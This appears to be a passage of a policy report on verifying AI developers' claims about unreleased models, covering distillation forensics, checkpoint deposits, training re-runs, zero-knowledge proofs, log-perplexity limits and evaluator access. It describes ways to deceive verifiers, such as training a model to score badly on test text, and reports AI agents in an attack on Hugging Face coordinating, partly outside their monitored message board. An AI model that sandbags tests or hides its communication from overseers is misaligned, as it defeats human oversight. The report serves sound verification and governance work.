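Some teachers are only partly available because their developers let anyone query them but hide the reasoning that comes before the final answer. DeepSeek-R1 shows its reasoning, and its output on one set of prompts averaged about 5,100 words, compared with 284 for the final answers alone. When Rawat and colleagues used only the final answers, they no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models.

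Final answers can still carry a trace of the teacher. The same method identified Llama-3.3-70B, which writes no separate reasoning, as the teacher of all seven of its students. The problem with R1 was probably that its students had learned from long reasoning, but the verifier compared them with short answers.

A developer that distils its own unreleased model can also train the student on the full reasoning, while outsiders see at most a few final answers. A company that distils a competitor's model through a public service usually gets only the outputs available to everyone else, so final answers may be more useful for comparison in that case.

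Rawat and colleagues found a possible example when they examined GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as candidate teachers. OpenAI's own o1, a more obvious candidate, ranked low, but its hidden reasoning lowers its score. The researchers suggest that R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview may themselves have learned from o1. If so, GPT-OSS-120B could resemble them because all three share a teacher whose reasoning outsiders never saw.

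The researchers call this conclusion highly uncertain. They had no suitable earlier checkpoint of GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, as the reference. One of them also works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the suggestion that DeepSeek's model learned from an OpenAI model. Still, a verifier who took the ranking literally would have accused OpenAI of distilling a Chinese competitor's model, when the real teacher may have been OpenAI's own.

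### Recognising the family

Even if the teacher was never released, other models in its family may be public. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method for identifying the family a text comes from, such as GPT or Claude, instead of the exact model. ATLAS starts from an open-weight model and trains a small add-on for each family, which makes the model better at predicting that family's writing. It attributes a new text to the family whose add-on predicts it best.

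ATLAS was trained on one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested on three later versions of each. For Claude, the training version was Opus 4.6 and the later ones were Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Guessing at random among the five families would be right 20% of the time.

| Texts in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same versions and kinds of writing as in training | 99.7% |
| Same versions, new kinds of writing | 98.0% |
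| Later versions, same kinds of writing | 84.3% |
| Later versions, new kinds of writing | 74.3% |

The later versions are a reasonable stand-in for unreleased models, because ATLAS had seen none of their output. The results suggest that a hidden model would share many writing patterns with related public models. But the developers had prepared all of these versions for customers, and a research model that never went through that preparation might write quite differently.

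The family's habits also pass to students. Ko and colleagues took six public models with documented teachers, two each from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, and scored each text by

*z*<sub>*k*</sub> = (*g*<sub>*k*</sub> − μ<sub>*k*</sub>) / σ<sub>*k*</sub>

where *g*<sub>*k*</sub> is how much the add-on for family *k* improves the prediction of the text, and μ<sub>*k*</sub> and σ<sub>*k*</sub> are the average and standard deviation of that improvement for texts by Mistral and Llama models. The family with the highest *z* wins. ATLAS matched all six students to the right family, with between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts pointing to it.

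Ko and colleagues then applied the method to models whose developers have not reported any such teacher. ATLAS attributed 93.8% of the texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo to Claude, and 90.6% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. These shares are as high as those of the known students, but the researchers do not claim that distillation took place. For about 70% of the texts by two comparison models, Falcon3-7B-Instruct and Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, none of the add-ons improved prediction. This makes the high shares less likely to be an artefact. But the comparison models are smaller and older, and newer models may have picked up a chatbot's style from web pages or shared datasets.

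Even a correct family match would not show whether the teacher had been released. ATLAS could output "Claude" for text from either an unreleased Claude model or Claude Opus 5.

### When a developer distils its own model

The hardest case for a verifier is a developer that secretly fine-tunes one of its public models on answers from its own unreleased model. The fine-tuned model will probably resemble the developer's other models, but it would do so even without the hidden teacher, because developers reuse data, training methods and preferred styles from one model to the next. ATLAS can recognise later versions of a model family only because of this reuse.

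Suppose 85% of the student's texts would match the developer's family whether or not the hidden teacher existed. Observing 85% would then give the verifier no reason to change its mind. The same result would be much more informative if the student came from another company, because such a student is less likely to share the family's habits anyway.

Adding the developer's public models to the pool does not solve this problem for text-only tests. Jang and colleagues found that once the pool included R1's sibling models, every other text-only method they tried did as badly as SCOUT, identifying R1 as the teacher of only one of its seven public students.

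SCOUT's arithmetic helps explain why. In the earlier example, the student's average distance from candidate X was 0.30. If its distances from nine other candidates averaged 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10, X's score would be −2. Adding a sibling of X whose answers are all 0.10 from the student's would lower the other candidates' average to 0.46 and raise the standard deviation to about 0.15. X's score would then weaken to about −1, which no longer looks unusual, even though the student writes as much like X as before.

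Reference-based detection handled the sibling models much better, because patterns the student already had at the earlier checkpoint largely cancel out. A checkpoint from just before the fine-tuning is therefore especially useful to a verifier who suspects same-developer distillation.

However, R1 was in the pool in all of those trials. Neither team reports a trial in which the pool contained the teacher's other students but not the teacher. In such a trial, the test might match one of those students instead, or return no match because several of them scored almost equally. If the developer had falsely declared the matched student as the teacher, the result would seem to confirm the declaration.

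Reference-based detection could also cast doubt on a false declaration, because it is good at confirming teachers that write out long reasoning. If a developer declares such a teacher and the test finds no trace of it, the verifier has good reason to question the declaration, unless later training has hidden the trace. A missing trace is only weak evidence against a declared teacher like Llama-3.3-70B, which the test usually failed to confirm.

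*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers plant a hidden statistical mark in a teacher model's text to make students trained on it easier to recognise. Here, however, the developer under inspection would hold the secret key to the mark.

### Published outputs as comparison material

A verifier may not need to run the teacher if enough of its text survives. Jang and colleagues reused answers that Rawat's team had stored, including some from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could still use the stored maths answers, but when they wanted that model's answers to new conversation prompts, their service no longer offered it, so they had to substitute Claude Sonnet 4.

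Companies have published some text by unreleased models, such as OpenAI's mathematical proofs. This may be enough text, since SCOUT usually identified R1 from only five maths prompts, and ATLAS, which Ko and colleagues trained on 1,000 short texts per family, was 80.1% accurate on later versions.

The kind of text is a bigger problem:

- Published proofs are finished answers, usually without the model's reasoning. Identification of R1 failed completely under that condition.
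- If the developer's staff edited the text, some of the habits in it could be theirs.
- SCOUT reads only the first 2,000 characters of an answer. In a mathematical paper these may be an abstract and some definitions, which look much the same whoever wrote them. A proof in Lean code has few ordinary sentences to analyse.
- The verifier needs other models' answers to the same prompts to know what is normal for such texts. Developers often publish the problem without the full instructions or the steps by which the model reached its answer.

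A verifier could measure how serious these difficulties are before relying on published text. GPT-6 Astra is a possible test case because OpenAI published ten of its results in August 2026, before releasing the model. The verifier could give the same ten problems to the released Astra and to other models, then check whether the August texts most closely match Astra's answers. If they don't, textual similarity is unlikely to identify a student's teacher, although changes to Astra before its release could also cause the mismatch.

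For now, an unreleased model's published outputs could provide a lead. A strong match between a student and the model's proofs would justify asking the developer for access to the model, though a failed match would be no reason to rule it out as the teacher.

### Suspicion, family or a specific model

A verifier with only public material can sometimes have reason to suspect that a declaration leaves out a teacher. For example, a test might find no trace of a declared teacher where it should have found one, or it might show that the student moved strongly towards several related models, with no one model standing out. Either result is enough to justify questioning the developer, but not to conclude that a hidden model exists.

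Three conditions should hold before a verifier claims that a student model learned from a particular model family. The student should come from a different developer than the family, many of its texts should point to that family, and texts from comparable models without such a teacher should not. If the family is Claude, the verifier could then write that the student's training probably included text from Claude models, or from other models that had learned from them. The verifier should also state that the teacher could be public or unreleased.

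The verifier needs a specific unreleased model's answers to the verifier's own prompts, preferably with the reasoning, to identify that model as the teacher. If the candidates are closely related, it also needs an earlier checkpoint of the student. In practice, the developer has to run the prompts under supervision or deposit a copy of the teacher. Otherwise, the verifier cannot tell whether there was one hidden teacher or several, and it learns nothing about the teacher's size or training compute.

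## Depositing checkpoints of unreleased models with a verifier

A developer can make an unreleased model available for testing by depositing a checkpoint, or a cryptographic fingerprint of one, with the verifier. The verifier can leave the deposit unopened until a question arises about a released model, perhaps a year later, and then test the internal model as it was when deposited.

Checkpoints are cheap to store. A trillion-parameter checkpoint takes 2 TB at two bytes per parameter, and Baker and colleagues put the price of a 2 TB drive at about $90. To resume training from a checkpoint, the verifier also needs the optimiser state, which holds the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. With the common Adam algorithm, these averages and a more precise copy of the weights usually add 12 bytes per parameter, bringing the total to 14 TB.

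### Three forms of deposit

The smallest deposit is a commitment, a fingerprint that a hash function calculates from the model file. A SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes long, whatever the size of the model. Changing even one bit of the weights changes the fingerprint, so the developer can't later pass off a different file as the original. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya suggests a treaty rule requiring developers to send an independent body commitments for every checkpoint and its training data, without revealing either.

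Developers can also chain commitments together, as in a ledger that *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes for valuing training data. Each entry records the step number, the documents used, some test results and a commitment to the new weights. The ledger's fingerprint after step *t* is

*h*<sub>*t*</sub> = SHA-256(*h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> followed by entry *t*)

so altering an early entry would change every later fingerprint, including those the verifier already holds.

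A commitment doesn't stop the developer from deleting the weights. Cankaya would treat a missing or mismatched file as a failed check, but a developer hiding a serious violation might prefer failing to letting the verifier see the model.

If the verifier holds an encrypted copy of the weights, the developer can't remove the evidence just by deleting the original. The developer can still refuse to decrypt the copy if it holds the only key, but giving the only key to the verifier would let the verifier read the model at any time. One solution is to split the key between the developer, the verifier and a third party so that any two of them can decrypt the copy. The verifier still can't tell whether the file contains weights or meaningless data until someone decrypts it, so the agreement should include occasional test decryptions.

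The developer and the verifier could instead keep the weights in a facility they guard together. Cankaya's design for testing confidential files puts at least three small computing clusters inside the developer's data centre, cut off from outside networks. The developer, the verifier and a third party each trust one of the clusters. The clusters all run the same test, and a result is released only if their results match. The design uses several clusters because rival states are unlikely to trust the same chip. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya offers the design for criticism and has not tested it as a whole.

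| Deposit | What the verifier holds | If the developer stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 32 bytes per checkpoint | The verifier cannot see the weights |
| Encrypted weights | 2 TB for a trillion parameters | The verifier and the third party can open the file together |
| Weights in a jointly secured facility | Shared control of the weights | Tests can continue only while inspectors keep access to the site |

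A sensible compromise would be to make a cryptographic commitment to every checkpoint but deposit the full weights of only a few. A thousand checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, including optimiser state, would need 14,000 TB of storage, while their commitments would need 32 kilobytes.

### From the first commitment to a test

The procedure could have five steps:

1. Before training, the developer commits the initial weights, the training data and the code.
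2. During training, it commits a checkpoint at agreed intervals, and the verifier records when each commitment arrived.
3. Before staff or internal agents use a version of the model, or the model writes training text for another, the developer deposits that version's full weights.
4. Once the commitments are fixed, the verifier chooses at random which checkpoints to examine.
5. The facility runs the agreed tests and releases only the result.

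Waiting until release would be too late, because staff may already have used the model for weeks, and some models are never released. The order of steps 2 and 4 also matters, because a developer who knew which checkpoints the verifier would examine could keep honest records for only those checkpoints.

In addition to random checks, the agreement should list the events that require a particular deposit to be opened. These could include a forensic inconsistency, a serious incident, or the release of a model that the deposited one may have been used to train. The agreement should also set a deadline for the developer to produce the files, since a developer under suspicion has reason to delay.

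By default, a test might output only "compliant" or "not compliant". Baker and colleagues would let the verifier ask for more detail during an investigation, but they warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some of the training data.

### Re-running training between checkpoints

To check the number of training tokens *D* in the formula 6*ND*, the verifier can load one checkpoint and repeat the declared training to see whether it produces the next one. If the records cover the whole run, the tokens in all the segments between checkpoints add up to *D*.

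The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole run. If a share *p* of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of segments are false, the chance that 60 random checks catch at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. Cankaya calculates that the same confidence requires about 300 checks if 1% are false and 3,000 if 0.1% are. For a long training run, the number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of segments.

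The computing needed to re-run segments depends on their length. Model E from the earlier example has 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. If the developer saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, re-running 60 segments would take 6% of the original computing, or about two months on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. With 10,000 checkpoints, it would take six days on the same chips, but storing the checkpoints with optimiser state would need 42,000 TB. The developer could store fewer and regenerate the rest on request, provided its chips give exactly the same result every time.

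Random checks are unlikely to find a single false join. If a developer presented parts of two different runs as one, only the segment at the join would fail a check. With 10,000 segments, 60 random checks would find it only 0.6% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights and checking that each checkpoint shows especially strong memorization of its most recent training data.

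A developer finds it harder to construct a false training history if the initial weights and the order of the data are drawn at random by a method it can't control. But reinforcement learning generates data during training, so nobody can fix the order in advance. A developer could also submit "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the data, so the verifier must inspect the code. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments and that new attacks may defeat them.

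Honest records will also contain some mismatches. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites rates of one undetected hardware error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Training E would take about 25 million chip-hours, so 250 to 2,500 errors could affect between 2% and 22% of its 10,000 segments. If the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, it would accuse honest developers. It should instead measure how far apart the mismatched results are, and test honest runs beforehand to learn what ordinary errors look like.

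### Comparing a deposited teacher with a released student

With a deposited teacher, the verifier could get answers to its own prompts without relying on the developer to run the model. A few hundred answers would be enough for the reference-based method of Rawat and colleagues. The facility would then calculate how well the student predicts the answers and release only the scores, keeping the teacher's reasoning confidential.

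The developer would also have to deposit the student's earlier checkpoint, which that method uses as its reference, and the version of the teacher that wrote the training text, because a later version might write differently.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could show where machine-written training data came from by producing the program that generated it. If the developer had recorded the prompts and settings, the verifier could pick some of the student's training texts at random and rerun the deposited teacher with those records. If the teacher reproduced the texts word for word, the verifier would know that the teacher could have written them, which a similar style alone can't establish. This check would also work for text used in pre-training.

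Training records could help a developer who truthfully denies using a teacher model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reviews evidence that tests on a finished model cannot reliably show whether a particular text was in its training data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes fast fingerprints of every training step that could prove whether the text was used. The proof would cover only the training that the fingerprints recorded.

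### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Here the statement could be that the committed code and data turn one committed checkpoint into the next. The verifier would not need to see the weights, so nobody would have to build a jointly secured facility.

So far, such proofs work only for small models or small parts of the task. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the Kaizen system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a small image model. Cankaya cites another system, zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, a task that involves no training.

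Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could make proofs affordable for frontier models. The developer's chips would repeat a training step at normal speed, and the proof would check only randomly chosen numbers from the result. Checking 4,605 entries in a table would miss an error affecting at least 1% of them with a probability of only 10<sup>−20</sup>. The researchers estimate these costs for a model like Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters:

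| What the proof covers | Time on 1,024 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | Up to 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| One complete training step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

At about $14,000 per step, proving all of a run's 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times an assumed training budget of $100 million. The researchers instead propose a mix of about 10,600 checks, most of them small, for $326,000. Making the chips calculate in a fixed order, so that repeating a step gives exactly the same numbers, would cost more. Together with the fingerprinting, it would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training.

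Catching a large breach of a compute cap could take much less work. If model A had trained on 30 trillion tokens instead of the declared 15 trillion, half the recorded steps would use undeclared data, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such step. If the developer left those steps out of the record, the verifier would need an independent count, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would get from devices that monitor traffic between the training computers. The verifier would need these devices anyway, because without them a developer could produce consistent commitments for training that never happened.

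These figures are estimates, except for some measurements of the slowdown on a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers know of no zero-knowledge proof that covers a full training step of a language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use. They call this the riskiest part of the plan and say failure would force a redesign. They expect a working demonstration in about 36 months, around mid-2029. The basic design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, all of which frontier developers use. Re-running segments in a guarded facility is therefore the more realistic option for now.

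### OpenAI's proposed limit on log-perplexity

A compute cap requires records of the whole run, but a verifier could check a limit on log-perplexity with a single deposited checkpoint. This is the same prediction error that the reference-based distillation test uses, but on text the model has not trained on:

ℓ = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

*T* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. Lower values mean better predictions.

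On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for using log-perplexity to compare developers' models and set common limits. He gives these figures for OpenAI's models after pre-training:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
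| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | Unknown |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range by the time anyone first uses them. He also proposes a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. The limit would apply to development, so it would cover internal models too. He did not set a value or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

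He acknowledges four weaknesses. Developers use different training data and test texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also doesn't capture improvements made outside pre-training, such as step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, so small gains may matter more as models approach it. The published figures come from OpenAI's own codebase, so outsiders normally can't repeat the measurements.

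#### Replies to the proposal

Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, collected many of the replies. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, welcomed the figures and called perplexity a natural quantity to limit. A METR colleague, writing in a personal capacity, thought limiting perplexity was better than limiting compute alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement.

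Mowshowitz supports publishing the figures but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. Most of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from post-training. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed almost all of that progress, which is a serious problem if the aim is to limit dangerous abilities.

Microsoft gave the most practical reply by measuring its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and reporting 0.819. The two companies use the same tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, so their figures are directly comparable. But Microsoft was reporting on its own model, and most developers have neither the test set nor the same tokeniser.

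### How a verifier could measure log-perplexity fairly

A tokeniser that divides text into longer pieces leaves fewer but harder predictions. A developer could therefore raise its log-perplexity, and appear to stay within a limit, by using longer tokens. Microsoft suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total error by the length of the original text:

bits per byte = ℓ × *T* / (*B* × ln 2)

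where *B* is the number of bytes in the text. Suppose two models read the same million bytes. The first model's tokeniser produces 250,000 tokens, with a log-perplexity of 0.80, and the second produces 200,000, with 0.95. The first model seems better, but it needs 0.289 bits per byte and the second only 0.274. The second model predicts the text better.

The choice of text also matters because OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's code, having trained on similar code. A fairer test would use several kinds of text from different sources and report a separate result for each. The verifier could also run some open-weight models on the same texts to see how difficult the texts are. All models should see the same amount of preceding text, since more context makes prediction easier. They should also be at the same stage of training, because post-training changes how models predict.

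Under a limit, developers would want their models to look worse than they are. A developer could exclude text resembling the test set from the training data, or train the model to do badly on it. The verifier should therefore choose the test texts after the deposit, keep them secret, and preferably include some written after training ended.

The developer could also flatten the model's probabilities so that it always seemed less certain. This would worsen the score but leave the order of its predictions unchanged, and the verifier could correct for it by rescaling the probabilities using a separate sample. The verifier could also re-run the last training segments to check for a sudden loss of predictive ability just before the deposit, which would be suspicious.

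Testing E on 10 million tokens would take about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, or one six-millionth of its training compute.

### Theft and secrecy

Developers will object that every deposit gives thieves another target. A thief with access to an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy 2 TB in under five hours. Commitments avoid this risk because they contain no weights. For full deposits, Cankaya proposes keeping the files on the developer's premises. Confidential data would then not leave the building, even encrypted, which is a good reason to prefer this arrangement to giving the verifier an encrypted copy that a thief could keep until the key leaked.

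The verifier's own equipment might leak data through radio signals, power lines or the timing of its messages. Cankaya thinks filters and deliberate noise can keep such leaks in a data centre below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, copying 2 TB would take more than 500 years. But a short secret, such as a detail of the model's design, could leak in seconds, so the test facility would need stricter protection than the data centre around it. Even deliberately failing a test could transmit one bit, so Cankaya would limit how many failures are allowed before an investigation.

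Training data may include medical records or classified documents that the developer would otherwise delete. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the data, keeping it in its owner's jurisdiction, or storing only a small sample. The verifier could use fingerprints of the data to choose the sample without seeing the data itself. Storing only a sample would reduce the harm from a leak but limit which training segments the verifier could re-run.

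Deposits could also give a verifier too much power if it controlled every developer's most capable models. Separate facilities and split keys would reduce this danger, but each additional facility is another place where something could go wrong.

### Models that the developer never deposits

Like tests on declared models, deposits can't show what the developer kept back. Every sampled training segment of deposited models A to D could match its records even if the developer had trained models E and F on other chips without depositing them. The verifier can add up the computing time behind the deposits, but it needs evidence about the developer's chips and electricity use to know whether any time is missing.

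The deposits might still lead the verifier to E if E generated a third of A's training text. If the verifier asked where ten random documents from that text came from, there would be a 98% chance that E had generated at least one. The developer would then have to deposit E, admit that it could not reproduce the text, or give a false source. A false source might go undetected if the developer claimed that it had collected the text from the web. Neither the deposits nor the questions would lead the verifier to F, which generated no text for the other models.

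A register of commitments would become useful again if someone else revealed E. If an employee gave the verifier a copy of E's weights, for example, the verifier could calculate their fingerprint and look for it in the register. Finding no match would not prove that the developer had left E out, because the developer might have deposited a slightly different version. But if the weights were also unrelated to every deposited model, the verifier would have strong evidence of the omission.

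## Examining unreleased models on the developer's premises

A verifier can examine a model that never leaves the developer's computers. The verifier can send prompts and read the answers, including reasoning that outsiders don't normally see. If the developer also lets it run programs on the weights, it can use most forensic tests, even if it may take away only the results. To learn about training compute, or about models the developer has not mentioned, it needs training records and conversations with staff.

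By December 2026, outside evaluators had several such arrangements with American developers. All were voluntary and were meant to judge safety, not to check declarations about training.

### Government testing before release

America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and built an attack exploiting them that worked about half the time. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, UK AISI received prototypes, internal policy documents and versions with some protections removed to test safeguards against biological misuse. This was considerable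 access to unreleased models, but OpenAI chose what to provide, and the two bodies studied how the models behaved, not how OpenAI had trained them.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished the framework for these reviews by early August but had not published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted Astra.

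A review 30 days before release can begin after staff have started using the model. For Claude Mythos Preview, it would have begun 12 days after Anthropic's staff got access. A model that its developer never plans to release would not get a review. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

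### Evaluators and auditors inside companies

In September 2026 Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as the company's first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Embedded evaluators could watch models during training, follow decisions about their use and talk to staff, so they might find a model that nobody had shown them. But Anthropic says no standards yet exist for what they may see or how they should report.

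OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developer. They will see selected unreleased models, checkpoints and training data.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can sample checkpoints and read records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within it.
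- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but cannot publish results about purely internal models.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This access is more useful for forensics than the government tests because it includes checkpoints and training data, but each organisation sees only what its agreement covers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that in October METR had asked for employee-level access to code and infrastructure, including training code.

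The restrictions on talking to staff matter most for completeness. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. An evaluator would be most likely to find staff mentioning a model it did not know about in those messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

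The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, also provides for outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the auditors are to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, but the Accord sets no common method and creates no government-appointed auditor. An auditor could assess these systems without learning how many models the company has. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its four assessors support its commitments under the Accord, so the Accord may add little to the access they already have. Illinois will require third-party audits from January 2028, but Transformer points out that these will check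 only whether companies follow their own safety plans.

### METR's investigations

After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) says that OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had requested. They could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves. They also could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. How training had produced the behaviour was out of scope, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model, the details a forensic examiner would have wanted most.

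OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. To test whether this collection was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from a separate record, the message board the agents had used to coordinate, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

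A verifier could use the same method to look for undeclared models. It would pick random entries from a record the developer keeps for other reasons, such as a computing cluster's job log, and ask which declared model each entry belongs to. In the earlier example of a developer with six models, the undeclared E took about 80% of the training compute and F about 0.5%. If the log covered only the training of these models, 100 randomly chosen chip-hours would almost certainly include some of E's and have roughly a 40% chance of including some of F's. The check would fail if the developer had altered the log or trained the model on another cluster. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem because some agents also communicated outside the message board.

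Two other METR projects examined which models a company had, as well as how a single model behaved. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their "most capable internal model(s)". Requesting these is better than requesting models about to be released, but each company decided which of its models met the description.

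Later in the year, METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data to find out how quickly the company's models were improving. METR believed it could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the recent acceleration. Anthropic also told METR about three unreleased models, labelled Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, and about another from 2022, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is close to the list of models that a verifier needs. However, Anthropic's staff use different codenames, so if an employee mentioned a model by codename, METR might not know whether it was one of the three.

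### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who chooses the models | Training records | Would it learn of a model it was not shown? | Who pays | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing (CAISI, UK AISI, 30-day reviews) | Developer | None reported | No | Governments fund the institutes | No duty to publish 30-day reviews |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Not settled | Promised | Possibly, with employee-like access | Anthropic | Not settled |
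| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI, by agreement with each | Selected checkpoints and data for Apollo and METR | Unlikely | METR takes no payment; unclear for the others | Reports with redactions; Transluce nothing on internal-only models |
| Accord auditors | Not specified | Not specified | Not necessarily | Not specified | Not specified |
| METR at four companies | Each company | General information on progress | Unlikely | METR takes no payment | Its own report, without details the companies withheld |
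| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions | Out of scope | Only if the model took part | Unpaid, but OpenAI supplied computing credits | A report, which OpenAI could redact |
| METR's review of Anthropic | Anthropic | Training end dates and benchmark scores | Not reliably | METR takes no payment | Its own conclusions, with some key findings redacted |

### What access has revealed

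Access to internal data can expose a misleading public statement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Outsiders would have struggled to discover this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone with only the public models could still argue that progress had not sped up apart from a single jump. The internal models' scores made that argument untenable.

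Evaluators have also published conclusions that a developer would not have welcomed. METR (2026) wrote that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was in a weaker position when it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that nobody should regard that work as an audit, because METR lacked the necessary access and had signed non-disclosure agreements.

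### The evaluators' own objections

METR is unusually open about the drawbacks of voluntary access in its account of its four-company project. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Because METR depends on good relations with developers, it objected only to fairly serious redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but such a report is likely to be somewhat more favorable to the companies than the evidence alone would justify.

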